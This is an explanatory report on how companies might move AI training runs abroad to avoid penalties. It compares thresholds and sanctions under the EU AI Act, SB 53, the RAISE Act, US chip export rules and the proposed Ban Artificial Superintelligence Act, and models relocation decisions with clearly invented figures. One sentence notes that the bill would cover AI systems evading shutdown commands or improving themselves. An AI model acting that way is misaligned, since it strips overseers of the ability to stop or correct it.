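# Jurisdictional arbitrage and penalties for unauthorised AI training and compute hosting

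## What counts as unauthorised AI training or hosting, and how can it move abroad?

Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity, a company or an asset in one country to escape the stricter law of another. Companies have long done this in tax and shipping, and governments that want to control the training of powerful AI systems have reason to expect it there too. In the simplest case, a country forbids companies to train AI models above a certain size without a licence. A company there fails to get one, so it rents a data centre in another country, sends its data and code over the network, and collects the finished model some months later. Whether it has broken a law, and whether anyone could punish it, depends on where the machines are, who owns them, where the company is legally based and where its engineers work.

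No law in force appears to make an unlicensed AI training run a crime in itself, so the offence is hypothetical. The nearest real parallel is US export controls, which keep Nvidia's most powerful AI chips out of China. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of these chips in Malaysia instead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The controls stopped Nvidia from shipping the chips to China, but no rule forbade ByteDance to train a model. The parallel therefore shows how training can move abroad but offers little evidence of how companies would respond to a criminal penalty.

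### Training, FLOP and thresholds

A model is essentially a large set of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting those numbers until its output improves. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take a thousand such chips about a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

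A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty, pause or ban applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25. Above it, a company must notify the European Commission, test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither rule requires a company to get permission to train. Unauthorised training means training without a permission the law requires, or in breach of a ban or pause. A company that exceeds the EU threshold without telling the Commission has breached a duty to notify, which is less serious than unauthorised training.

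Bans and licences for AI training exist so far only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify the amount of compute above which training would be banned outright. These thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also require monitoring of every run above 10^22 FLOP, an amount sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can reach in about a week. The treaty's ban would have applied to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If two countries chose ban thresholds from opposite ends of the range, a run hundreds of times over one country's limit could be lawful, with a licence, in the other.

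Hosting can be unauthorised too. Compute hosting means owning, running or renting out the data-centre hardware on which someone else trains or runs a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would gather all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Under such a rule, a large private cluster would be illegal even if no one had trained a model on it.

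### Whom a penalty can target

Companies train the largest models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Few developers want to pay for such a building, so many rent capacity from a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the cloud company a natural point of control. It holds billing records and basic data on how heavily the machines are used, which is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its total computation in FLOP. It can also cut the customer off. The argument is weaker where the developer and host are the same firm, as with Google, or close partners, because both then gain from not reporting unauthorised training.

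The Malaysian deal shows how many parties a single training project can involve. ByteDance is the developer. Aolani Cloud, a young company, was to own and run the cluster, Aivres was to supply the servers, and Nvidia makes the chips inside them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the cluster at about $2.5 billion, where Aolani had until then operated roughly $100 million worth of hardware, and notes that it was not clear who was funding the expansion. Anyone who lends on that scale is also a possible target, as are the executives who approve a run and the staff who carry it out. Some deals also involve a cloud reseller, which rents capacity from the data centre's owner and sublets it.

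Lawyers already see legal risk along this whole chain. When the US government tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the law firm Katten warned anyone who might "own, operate, finance or supply hardware to data centers" outside the United States (*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### What can move

"Moving abroad" covers four different things, and each leaves something behind that the home state can still reach.

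| What moves | What happens | What stays within the home state's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The workload | The company rents machines abroad and sends its data and code there | The company, its executives, its staff and its money |
| The hardware | Chips go to a data centre abroad | The developer, and any chip supplier or lender based at home |
| The legal seat | The company, or its parent, registers in another country | Offices and staff that remain, and sales to home customers |
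| The people | Researchers and executives relocate | Their citizenship, and any assets they leave |

A firm can make these moves separately or together. ByteDance sent a workload abroad and kept its headquarters in China, though it also has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Aolani runs its business in Malaysia under a holding company in the Cayman Islands. None of this proves that either firm intended to escape the law, since firms open offices where the engineers are and investors use Cayman companies for many reasons. But it does mean that a penalty on "companies established here" and a penalty on "training carried out here" would apply to different parts of the same project.

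The workload is the easiest of the four to send far away, and training is easier to move than most computing because no user is waiting for a reply. A chatbot has to answer within moments, which ties its machines to the region where its users live. Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) calls the delay on outside networks irrelevant to training, which can therefore take place in remote locations. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) finds that only some inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, is flexible enough to move, and even a task that can tolerate delay may depend on data stored elsewhere.

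Chinese firms divide the work the same way. Data-centre professionals told the magazine *Caijing* in 2026 that "train abroad, run at home" had become a common compromise. The news site 华尔街见闻 published the article as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk to Chinese companies of using South-East Asian computing power is rising").

Heim and colleagues point out that, with current methods, the chips for a large training run have to be in one place because they exchange data constantly. A developer moving abroad therefore needs one very large site with power and cooling, and cannot split the job among a dozen small countries. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) found that companies preferred to run large training jobs near their main offices. That was before the Malaysian deals, and the preference looks more like a convenience than a constraint.

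### Lawful relocation and evasion

A company that moves its training abroad has relocated lawfully if its home law applies only within the country's borders. If that law also covers the company's conduct abroad, the move is evasion, because the company is still breaking the law, in a place where detection is harder. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money.

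Whether a developer can avoid a law by moving abroad depends largely on what the law covers. The EU AI Act mainly covers models and systems that a company offers in the EU, and systems whose output people use there, even if the company is based elsewhere. A developer that trains in the Gulf and sells in Paris is therefore still subject to the Act, though it could legally leave the Act's scope by giving up its European business altogether.

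US chip rules long applied to the physical goods, and renting chips remotely was lawful. Chinese companies could therefore rent computing capacity in third countries, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). *Caijing* listed three kinds of conduct that did bring liability: rental without a licence by an organisation on a US sanctions or export blacklist, deceit about who really controlled the customer, and smuggling chips into China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, issued a rule based on who the customer is. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will provide large amounts of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. This applies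 wherever the data centre is, and can cover chips already in place if the owner later starts renting them to such a customer. A rental contract that would have been lawful before the rule can therefore require a licence now, even if the chips stay where they are.

### Making a law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

International law accepts several grounds for a state to claim authority, of which territory is the least disputed. The Restatement (Fourth), a reference work on US foreign relations law excerpted in the open casebook H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognises a state's power to make law for persons, property and conduct within its borders. In the opening case, this favours the host country, where the machines are. The home country can arguably claim some territorial authority too, if engineers start and supervise the run from there.

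Nationality is the second ground for jurisdiction, and an old one. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, and *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) notes that this includes companies. A developer's home state can therefore still fully regulate it if it moves only its workload abroad, which is why its legal seat matters. A state can also use this ground to regulate a hosting company that is its national.

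Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, but 48% by value of investment. The latter figure is rough because it includes planned projects and uses money as a stand-in for computing power, and because the researchers could identify no operator for 36% of the value. Even so, it suggests that the US government could give orders to the operators of much of the hardware abroad. Chinese operators accounted for 5% of the value, probably an underestimate, and few other governments would have comparable reach. A mid-sized country would have to enforce a training ban without that power over operators abroad.

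The effects principle allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. It fits AI training badly because a training run abroad arguably has no effect at home until someone uses the model. Kamminga also observes that states rely on this principle far more in commercial cases than in criminal ones. A government that wanted to imprison someone for a foreign run by a foreign company would more likely invoke the protective principle, which covers threats to a state's essential interests, such as national security. Nobody contests that principle, but its conditions are so poorly defined that it is an uncertain basis for prosecution.

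A state's power to enforce its law abroad is much narrower than its power to make law for conduct there. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a specific rule permits it. That part of the judgment is settled, but scholars still differ over how freely a state may legislate for conduct abroad. Kamminga requires a sufficient connection between the state and the event, while Ryngaert, in *Jurisdiction*, treats other states' protests as the working test of whether a claim of jurisdiction is lawful.

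Foreign governments have successfully protested against US restrictions on their firms before. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it tried to penalise those that dealt in property confiscated by Cuba. It eventually suspended enforcement of both measures after other governments objected and passed laws to block them.

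A parliament can therefore make foreign training runs a crime, but its police cannot enter a data centre in Johor to enforce that law. The state can act on whatever comes within its own borders, such as a bank account, a travelling executive, a shipment of chips or access to its customers. For anything else, it needs the host country's help.

### What would count as evidence of arbitrage

New data centres in a country with weak rules are weak evidence that companies are avoiding stricter rules elsewhere, because companies also have ordinary reasons to build there. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models moving computing to where energy is plentiful and finds that this cuts construction costs by 43.7–46.7% and energy costs by 17.3–20.4%, without assuming any difference in penalties. Contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts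 at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to research that *Caijing* cites. Some of that growth would surely have happened without any US export rule. ByteDance, which earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, gave demand from users abroad as one reason for the Malaysian cluster.

A move abroad is evidence of arbitrage if it follows a change in the law and is not explained by power, land, cost or customers. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report of a steady shift to foreign data centres from April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the whole industry was expanding that year. According to the same report, DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans and continued training in China.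 Cheap foreign land and power were as available to DeepSeek as to its rivals, so the fact that it stayed is better evidence that the controls caused the others to move, though it is only one firm.

A second way to check whether law drove a move abroad is to see whether activity leaves again or stops growing once the destination tightens its rules too. The US rule of November 2026 makes that test possible, and the first reports came within weeks. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). These are only spending plans, but they suggest that activity may return to China and use different hardware, rather than stop or move to another country. A count of foreign data centres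 would not show that return.

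## How much do penalties differ between countries, and whom do they reach abroad?

Penalties would differ widely between countries if the US Congress passed a bill now before it. Under the bill, an executive who recklessly broke a pause on large training runs could go to prison for 20 years. The same run would break no known law in Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. The laws that legislatures have already passed differ much less in what they forbid, because they don't prohibit the training run itself.

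| Law | Conduct punished | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Who is liable | Connection to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of duties on documentation, notice and risk; misleading answers; refusing access to a model | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The model's provider | Placing the model on the EU market |
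| California SB 53 | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own safety framework | Above 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | The developer | No test based on the training site; the ordinary reach of California's courts |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Missing reports, false statements | Above 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The developer | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
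| US export controls | Supplying controlled chips or related services without a licence | Depends on the chip, the destination and the customer | Criminal: 20 years and $1 million. Civil: typically twice the value of the transaction | Anyone who takes part in the supply | Goods under US control anywhere, and US persons |
| China's generative AI measures of 2023 | Offering the public a service that breaks the rules | None in FLOP | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other statutes | The service provider | Service offered to the public in mainland China |
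| UK, Singapore, Malaysia, UAE | No known offence of training or hosting without permission | None | None | Nobody | None |

Illinois has enacted a law on frontier AI as well, SB 315.

California's SB 53 allows a company to train a model with 10^26 FLOP without seeking approval. But the state's attorney general can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or follow its safety framework, misstates the risks or does not report a serious incident.

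Article 101 of the EU Act allows much larger fines for the same sort of failing. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading answers to a request for information, refuses to let the Commission test a model, or ignores an order to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from sale. A withdrawal order is the closest the Commission comes to a ban, and it applies where the model is sold or served to customers, long after training has finished.

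US export law is the only law in the table that sets its own prison term. A person who wilfully ships controlled chips without a licence risks 20 years in prison, regardless of what anyone later trains on them.

China's 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public on the mainland and exempt research and development that the public cannot use. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor and serves users in Beijing therefore has the same obligations to the Chinese authorities as if it had trained the model in China.

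The last row covers the likely hosts. A company there must still obey laws on fraud and data protection, and it can commit an offence under local export law by sending restricted chips onward. These jurisdictions are permissive only in that they do not forbid the training, and France does not forbid it either. A company needs no AI-specific permission to start a run of 10^26 FLOP in either France or Malaysia, so penalties for unauthorised training do not currently differ between them.

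### Liability for the sale and liability for the site

A law can apply based on where the machines are or where the customers are. A developer can escape the first kind by moving its machines to another country, but to escape the second it would have to stop serving customers in the country that passed the law.

If France banned large training runs on its soil but not runs by French companies abroad, a developer in Paris could escape the ban by renting a cluster in the Gulf. It would keep its offices, staff and French customers, but would have to pay some rent and do some engineering work.

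Moving a workload to another country does not take a developer outside the EU Act, because the Act applies to sales in the EU. The developer can avoid it only by giving up its European customers, which would cost a firm with a large European business far more than moving the workload. A provider outside the EU must also usually appoint a representative inside it before selling there, so the Commission has someone to send its demands to.

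Market-based liability also has gaps. It applies only after a model has been trained, and a fine does not undo the training, so it comes too late if the danger lies in the training run itself or in theft of the model. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training ends. But only companies that place models on the EU market count as providers, so a military laboratory, or a non-EU firm that sells only in its own country, has no obligations to the Commission.

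If a customer trains a model in a Gulf data centre and fails to report it, the EU Act does not make the data centre's owner liable. A site-based law can easily reach the owner because the data centre cannot be moved, but only the state where it stands can pass such a law and enforce it there.

New York's RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer that moves its training to Ohio is still covered as long as New Yorkers use the model.

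Purely site-based rules are also spreading in the United States, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). In November, American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring that attributes the hostility largely to concerns about energy and the environment. These rules only restrict where a company can build, so a company blocked in one county can try to build in another, or in Malaysia, and train the same model there.

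### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main proposal to punish training itself comes from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. It would temporarily pause advanced AI and, separately, permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause is the easier one to apply. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The EU uses the same threshold to require companies to notify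 the European Commission of a training run that the US bill would forbid.

The pause would start at once and end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A hiring dispute or a hostile president could therefore prolong it for years. After the pause, a developer would need a charter from the department to work on advanced AI or sell it. To get one, it would have to open its digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the government (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). This is a licensing regime, so training advanced AI without a charter would be unauthorised in the full sense.

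The permanent ban, on superintelligence, is much vaguer. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When the sponsors introduced the bill, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions add a second test, whether a system could disempower humanity.

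A prosecutor could prove a breach of the pause from billing records and chip logs. The other offence would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a system surpasses people at most things, or could overthrow the government, and defence lawyers would have many grounds to dispute that.

The ban covers more than the pause appears to. It extends to owning or funding superintelligence, and to systems that show early signs of it, such as evading shutdown commands or improving themselves, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* ("US Democrats plan bill to ban super-AI permanently; violators face up to 20 years, as for nuclear weapons").

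Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that this maximum applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, who violate the law recklessly. In American criminal law, a person acts recklessly if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Recklessness is easier to prove than the wilful breach required in export prosecutions, and it could cover an executive who suspected that a training run would cross the limit and chose not to count the compute. HK01 adds that employees who are not decision-makers face a ten-year ban from the industry.

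Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. The government could also dissolve them, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Two other American bills show different ways to draw the line.

| Proposal | Conduct punished | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Who is liable | Connection to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
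| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause and charter | Training, modifying or releasing advanced AI during the pause; building or selling it later without a charter | 10^25 operations, adjustable | 20 years; dissolution and forfeiture for companies | Decision-makers, unaffiliated individuals, companies | Development or release in the US; reach abroad unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence | Capability, not FLOP | 20 years; dissolution and forfeiture for companies | As above | As above |
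| S. 321 (January 2025) | Advancing AI capabilities within China | AI of any size | Criminal penalties in the federal code | US persons | Nationality of the person, with the conduct in China |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme | Advanced AI systems | No upper limit reported; a minimum of $1 million a day | Whoever deploys the system | Deployment in US interstate or foreign commerce |

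S. 2938 is market-based like the EU Act, but it sets a minimum fine, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, puts at $1 million for each day of violation. S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, applies by nationality instead. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in January 2025, and according to its full title, it bars "United States persons" from working on AI in China.

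### Whether the ban would follow a run abroad

The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describes a broad ban on any person or entity developing or deploying superintelligence, but it does not mention Americans who train AI abroad or foreign companies that host them. For development in other countries, Sanders and Casar look to international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, which suggests that they did not expect the criminal penalties to address it.

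The words "no person" would probably not be enough by themselves to make the superintelligence bill apply abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), and general words such as "any person" do not normally overcome that presumption. The bill's sponsors compare its 20-year penalty with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal offence in that field, taking part in a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, also carries up to 20 years and expressly applies outside the country. Unless the bill has equally clear language, its effect abroad would depend on who is involved and where they are.

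An American developer that rents machines in Malaysia and directs the training run from San Francisco would be at serious risk of prosecution. Its executives approve the project and its engineers start the run in the United States, so a prosecutor could argue that the offence took place there. The sponsors also want to punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause, a description that fits this arrangement well. An American engineer who had moved to Kuala Lumpur and worked for a local company would have a much better defence.

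American penalties pose little threat to a foreign host with no American business. Aolani Cloud, which operates ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and American courts cannot dissolve a Cayman company. It matters far more whether the bill covers American companies that own data centres abroad, since they operate about 48% by value of the projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues examined. If it does, developers trying to escape the pause would lose access to much of the world's best hosting, but otherwise they could move to American-owned data centres abroad. The ban on funding superintelligence would be easier to apply to an investor in New York, because the investor acts within the United States.

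The bill would also bar companies from releasing new advanced systems in the United States during the pause, wherever the systems were trained, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that such systems would later need federal approval before deployment. In the EU, the threat of losing the market makes moving the training useless. That threat would be much weaker during an American pause, because a company that stayed at home could not release anything new either. A company that left would therefore lose no American sales of new models, and it could train and sell elsewhere in the meantime. The main risks of leaving would be prosecution and being refused a charter later.

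### Its prospects in Congress

Neither version has become law. The House bill is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and committees would start over.

They will have a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda on the first day. Wilkins says it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill. Even if they do, President Trump can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. One of his executive orders already rules out mandatory licensing before companies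 release new models, according to The Standard. The bill will probably return in January, but it is unlikely to become law while he is in office.

A milder law is more likely to pass. Crowell & Moring find support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt a risk management framework. Such a law would probably resemble California's and penalise companies that lack a framework. Companies could still train models without permission, so they would have no ban to escape by moving abroad.

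### Fines and the cost of a training run

By a rough calculation, some of these fines are small compared with the cost of a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that, about $14 million. Both figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so a developer's total cost would be higher.

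California's $1 million fine is therefore less than 1% of the cost of the smallest run that SB 53 covers, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is about 2%. The attorney general can seek fines for several violations, and a lawsuit would embarrass the company, but no company that can afford the run would move it to another continent to avoid the fine.

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with turnover above €500 million. The €15 million is about the price of the smallest training run above the EU threshold. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, several times the cost of renting compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP, though the Commission must scale the fine to the gravity and duration of the breach. S. 2938 would reach similar sums by fining $1 million a day, a total that would pass $140 million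 in less than five months.

Export law allows the largest quantifiable fine. A supplier that delivered a $2.5 billion cluster, the value of the Malaysian one, without a required licence could face a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value, or $5 billion. The company that trained on the chips might owe nothing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no comparable figure, because a company that the government dissolves loses all its assets within the government's reach.

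Most of these penalties are untested. The Commission's power to fine model providers began only on 2 August 2026. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the EU has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, but no fine under Article 101 is known. No penalty is known under SB 53 either, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's law has yet to start. There is no precedent for how large a fine the Commission would choose, or for whether it could collect from a company with no assets in Europe. American courts have, however, convicted people under export law for smuggling AI chips, though for the shipments and not for any training done on the chips.

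## When would a difference in penalties make moving worthwhile?

A company that wants to carry out an unauthorised training run gains by moving abroad if the move lowers the penalties it can expect by more than the move costs. The reasoning comes from economics, where Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a choice like any other. People commit it, on his account, if they expect to gain more than they would by spending their time and money on something else. Each penalty enters the calculation as its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Applied to relocation, moving pays if

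p·F − (q·F + r·G) > C

F is the home country's penalty, and p is the chance that the company incurs it if it stays. If the company moves, q is the chance that the home country still imposes F, G is the host country's penalty, and r is the chance that the company incurs G. C is the extra cost of moving, which excludes any chip rent the company would have paid at home anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 50% chance of having to pay a $600 million fine at home. The host country has no penalty, and moving there costs $150 million. If the company stays, its expected penalty is $300 million. If it moves and the home state still has a 30% chance of collecting the fine, the expected penalty is $180 million. Moving would save $120 million, which is less than it costs, so the company stays. If the chance of collection is only 10%, moving saves $240 million, so the company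 moves.

| Invented case | Expected penalty at home | Expected penalty after moving | Saving | Result if moving costs $150m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, no host penalty | $300m | $180m | $120m | Stays |
| q = 0.1, no host penalty | $300m | $60m | $240m | Moves |
| q = 0.1, host imposes a $100m fine half the time | $300m | $110m | $190m | Moves |
| q = 0.3, home fine raised to $1bn | $500m | $300m | $200m | Moves |

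The host is equally lenient in the first two cases, so only the home state's reach differs. The company breaks even on the move when q is 25%. If q is 10%, the host would need an expected penalty of $90 million to keep the company out, such as a $180 million fine imposed half the time. A country that hopes to attract data centres has little reason to adopt such a penalty. The home state's continuing reach can therefore matter more than the host's leniency.

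In the last row, a heavier fine at home drives out a company that would otherwise have stayed. Moving cuts the chance of paying the fine by 20 percentage points, which is worth more when the fine is larger. With these figures, moving becomes worthwhile once the fine exceeds $750 million. A government that raises its penalties without improving its ability to enforce them abroad may simply cause more companies to move.

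A company that stays may give up the run rather than break the law at home. When q is 10%, breaking the law abroad costs $210 million in moving costs and expected penalties. When q is 30%, the cheapest way to break the law is to stay, which costs $300 million in expected penalties. A company that values the run at $250 million would therefore move when q is 10% and give up the run when q is 30%.

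This arithmetic treats a 50% chance of losing $600 million as no worse than a certain loss of $300 million. In Becker's model, which allows for attitudes to risk, people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the chance of incurring it, and the reverse is true of people who like risk. A company would probably pay well over $300 million to avoid a 50% chance of a $600 million fine if that fine would bankrupt it.

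### Certainty against severity

The value of q depends on several steps. *Deterrence*, a review by the American criminologist Nagin, describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors bring a case, that a court convicts and that a sentence follows. To penalise a training run, the home state has to discover it, charge the company, prove the case and collect the fine.

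Suppose the chances at home are 80%, 70%, 90% and 100% (again invented), which combine to about 50%. If the run takes place abroad and they fall to 60%, 50%, 70% and 50%, the combined chance is only about 10%. Each step is moderately harder, but the company's overall risk falls by about four-fifths. If it still had enough assets at home to pay the fine, and the state could discover the run as easily as before, q would rise to 28% and the company in the example would stay.

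A parliament can raise F more easily than it can improve any of these steps. Becker pointed out that a higher chance of conviction requires more police, judges and juries, so governments face steady pressure to spend little on enforcement and punish severely instead. He also suggested that this could backfire, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high. For example, they might be reluctant to convict an engineer who miscounted FLOP if the sentence were 20 years.

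Nagin finds much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the sentence does. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than those of a comparable group who did not. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. The fifth study, a survey of young men across the United States, found that they knew their risk of jail had risen at that age, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently.

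Nagin concludes that lengthening short prison sentences deters crime, but lengthening already long ones adds little deterrence. If that applies to AI, doubling a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would change few decisions. But it may not apply well, because these studies cover teenagers, people with previous convictions and people who owed fines, while an AI executive has lawyers who read the statute and months to decide.

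The evidence on companies is more relevant here but much weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, the evidence on punitive sanctions was mixed, and most of the studies were of low quality. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, such as inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied between types of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently.

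Those results support regular inspections of data centres more than heavy statutory penalties. A home state cannot inspect data centres abroad without the host state's consent, so relocation would remove the measure with the strongest evidence behind it.

### When the penalty is prison

Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value of their lost freedom, so the same sentence costs a high earner more. One could add that sum to F for the head of an AI company. But a company and its executives do not share the risk of prison as they share a fine, since the company gets the savings from moving while the executive faces prison.

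An executive who stays behind when the workload moves can still be arrested. To lower that risk, they would have to emigrate, then avoid their home country and any country likely to extradite them. Few people would do that to save their employer $240 million. The company could raise their pay to compensate, but they would still have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

Nagin notes that offenders may lose their reputation, friends and work after an arrest, even without a conviction, and that these losses may harm them far more than the formal sentence. An executive who needs the trust of investors and corporate customers is especially exposed to such losses. A credible chance of arrest could therefore deter an executive from moving a project abroad, even if the home state had little hope of collecting a fine from a foreign subsidiary.

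### What ties a large run to a place

Delay is probably the largest cost of moving for a company that has to build its own site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Opening a US centre a year late costs about $543 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. A three-month delay costs $178 million, which is more than the moving cost in the invented example. The estimates are based mostly on public data, and the paper describes its conclusions as tentative.

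One set of estimates puts the time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries covered. A developer that can rent a finished cluster avoids nearly all of this wait. The delay from moving therefore depends heavily on whether the host country already has a spare cluster of the right size.

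Delay can also push companies out. Waiting a year for a licence to open a planned American data centre would cost its owner about as much as the invented fine. With that delay, the United States falls from near the top of the ranking to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Finland applies the EU AI Act, so a company driven out by slow licensing might well choose a country for its quick licensing rather than its lax rules. Waiting for a licence needed only for the training run would cost much less, since the owner could use the machines for other work in the meantime.

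Computing hardware makes up most of the capital cost of a data centre. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost $4.4 billion, including $3 billion of hardware that the owner could in principle ship elsewhere if export licences allowed it. Most of the other $1.4 billion is in land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. A departing owner would lose only part of that amount, because another company could take over the site.

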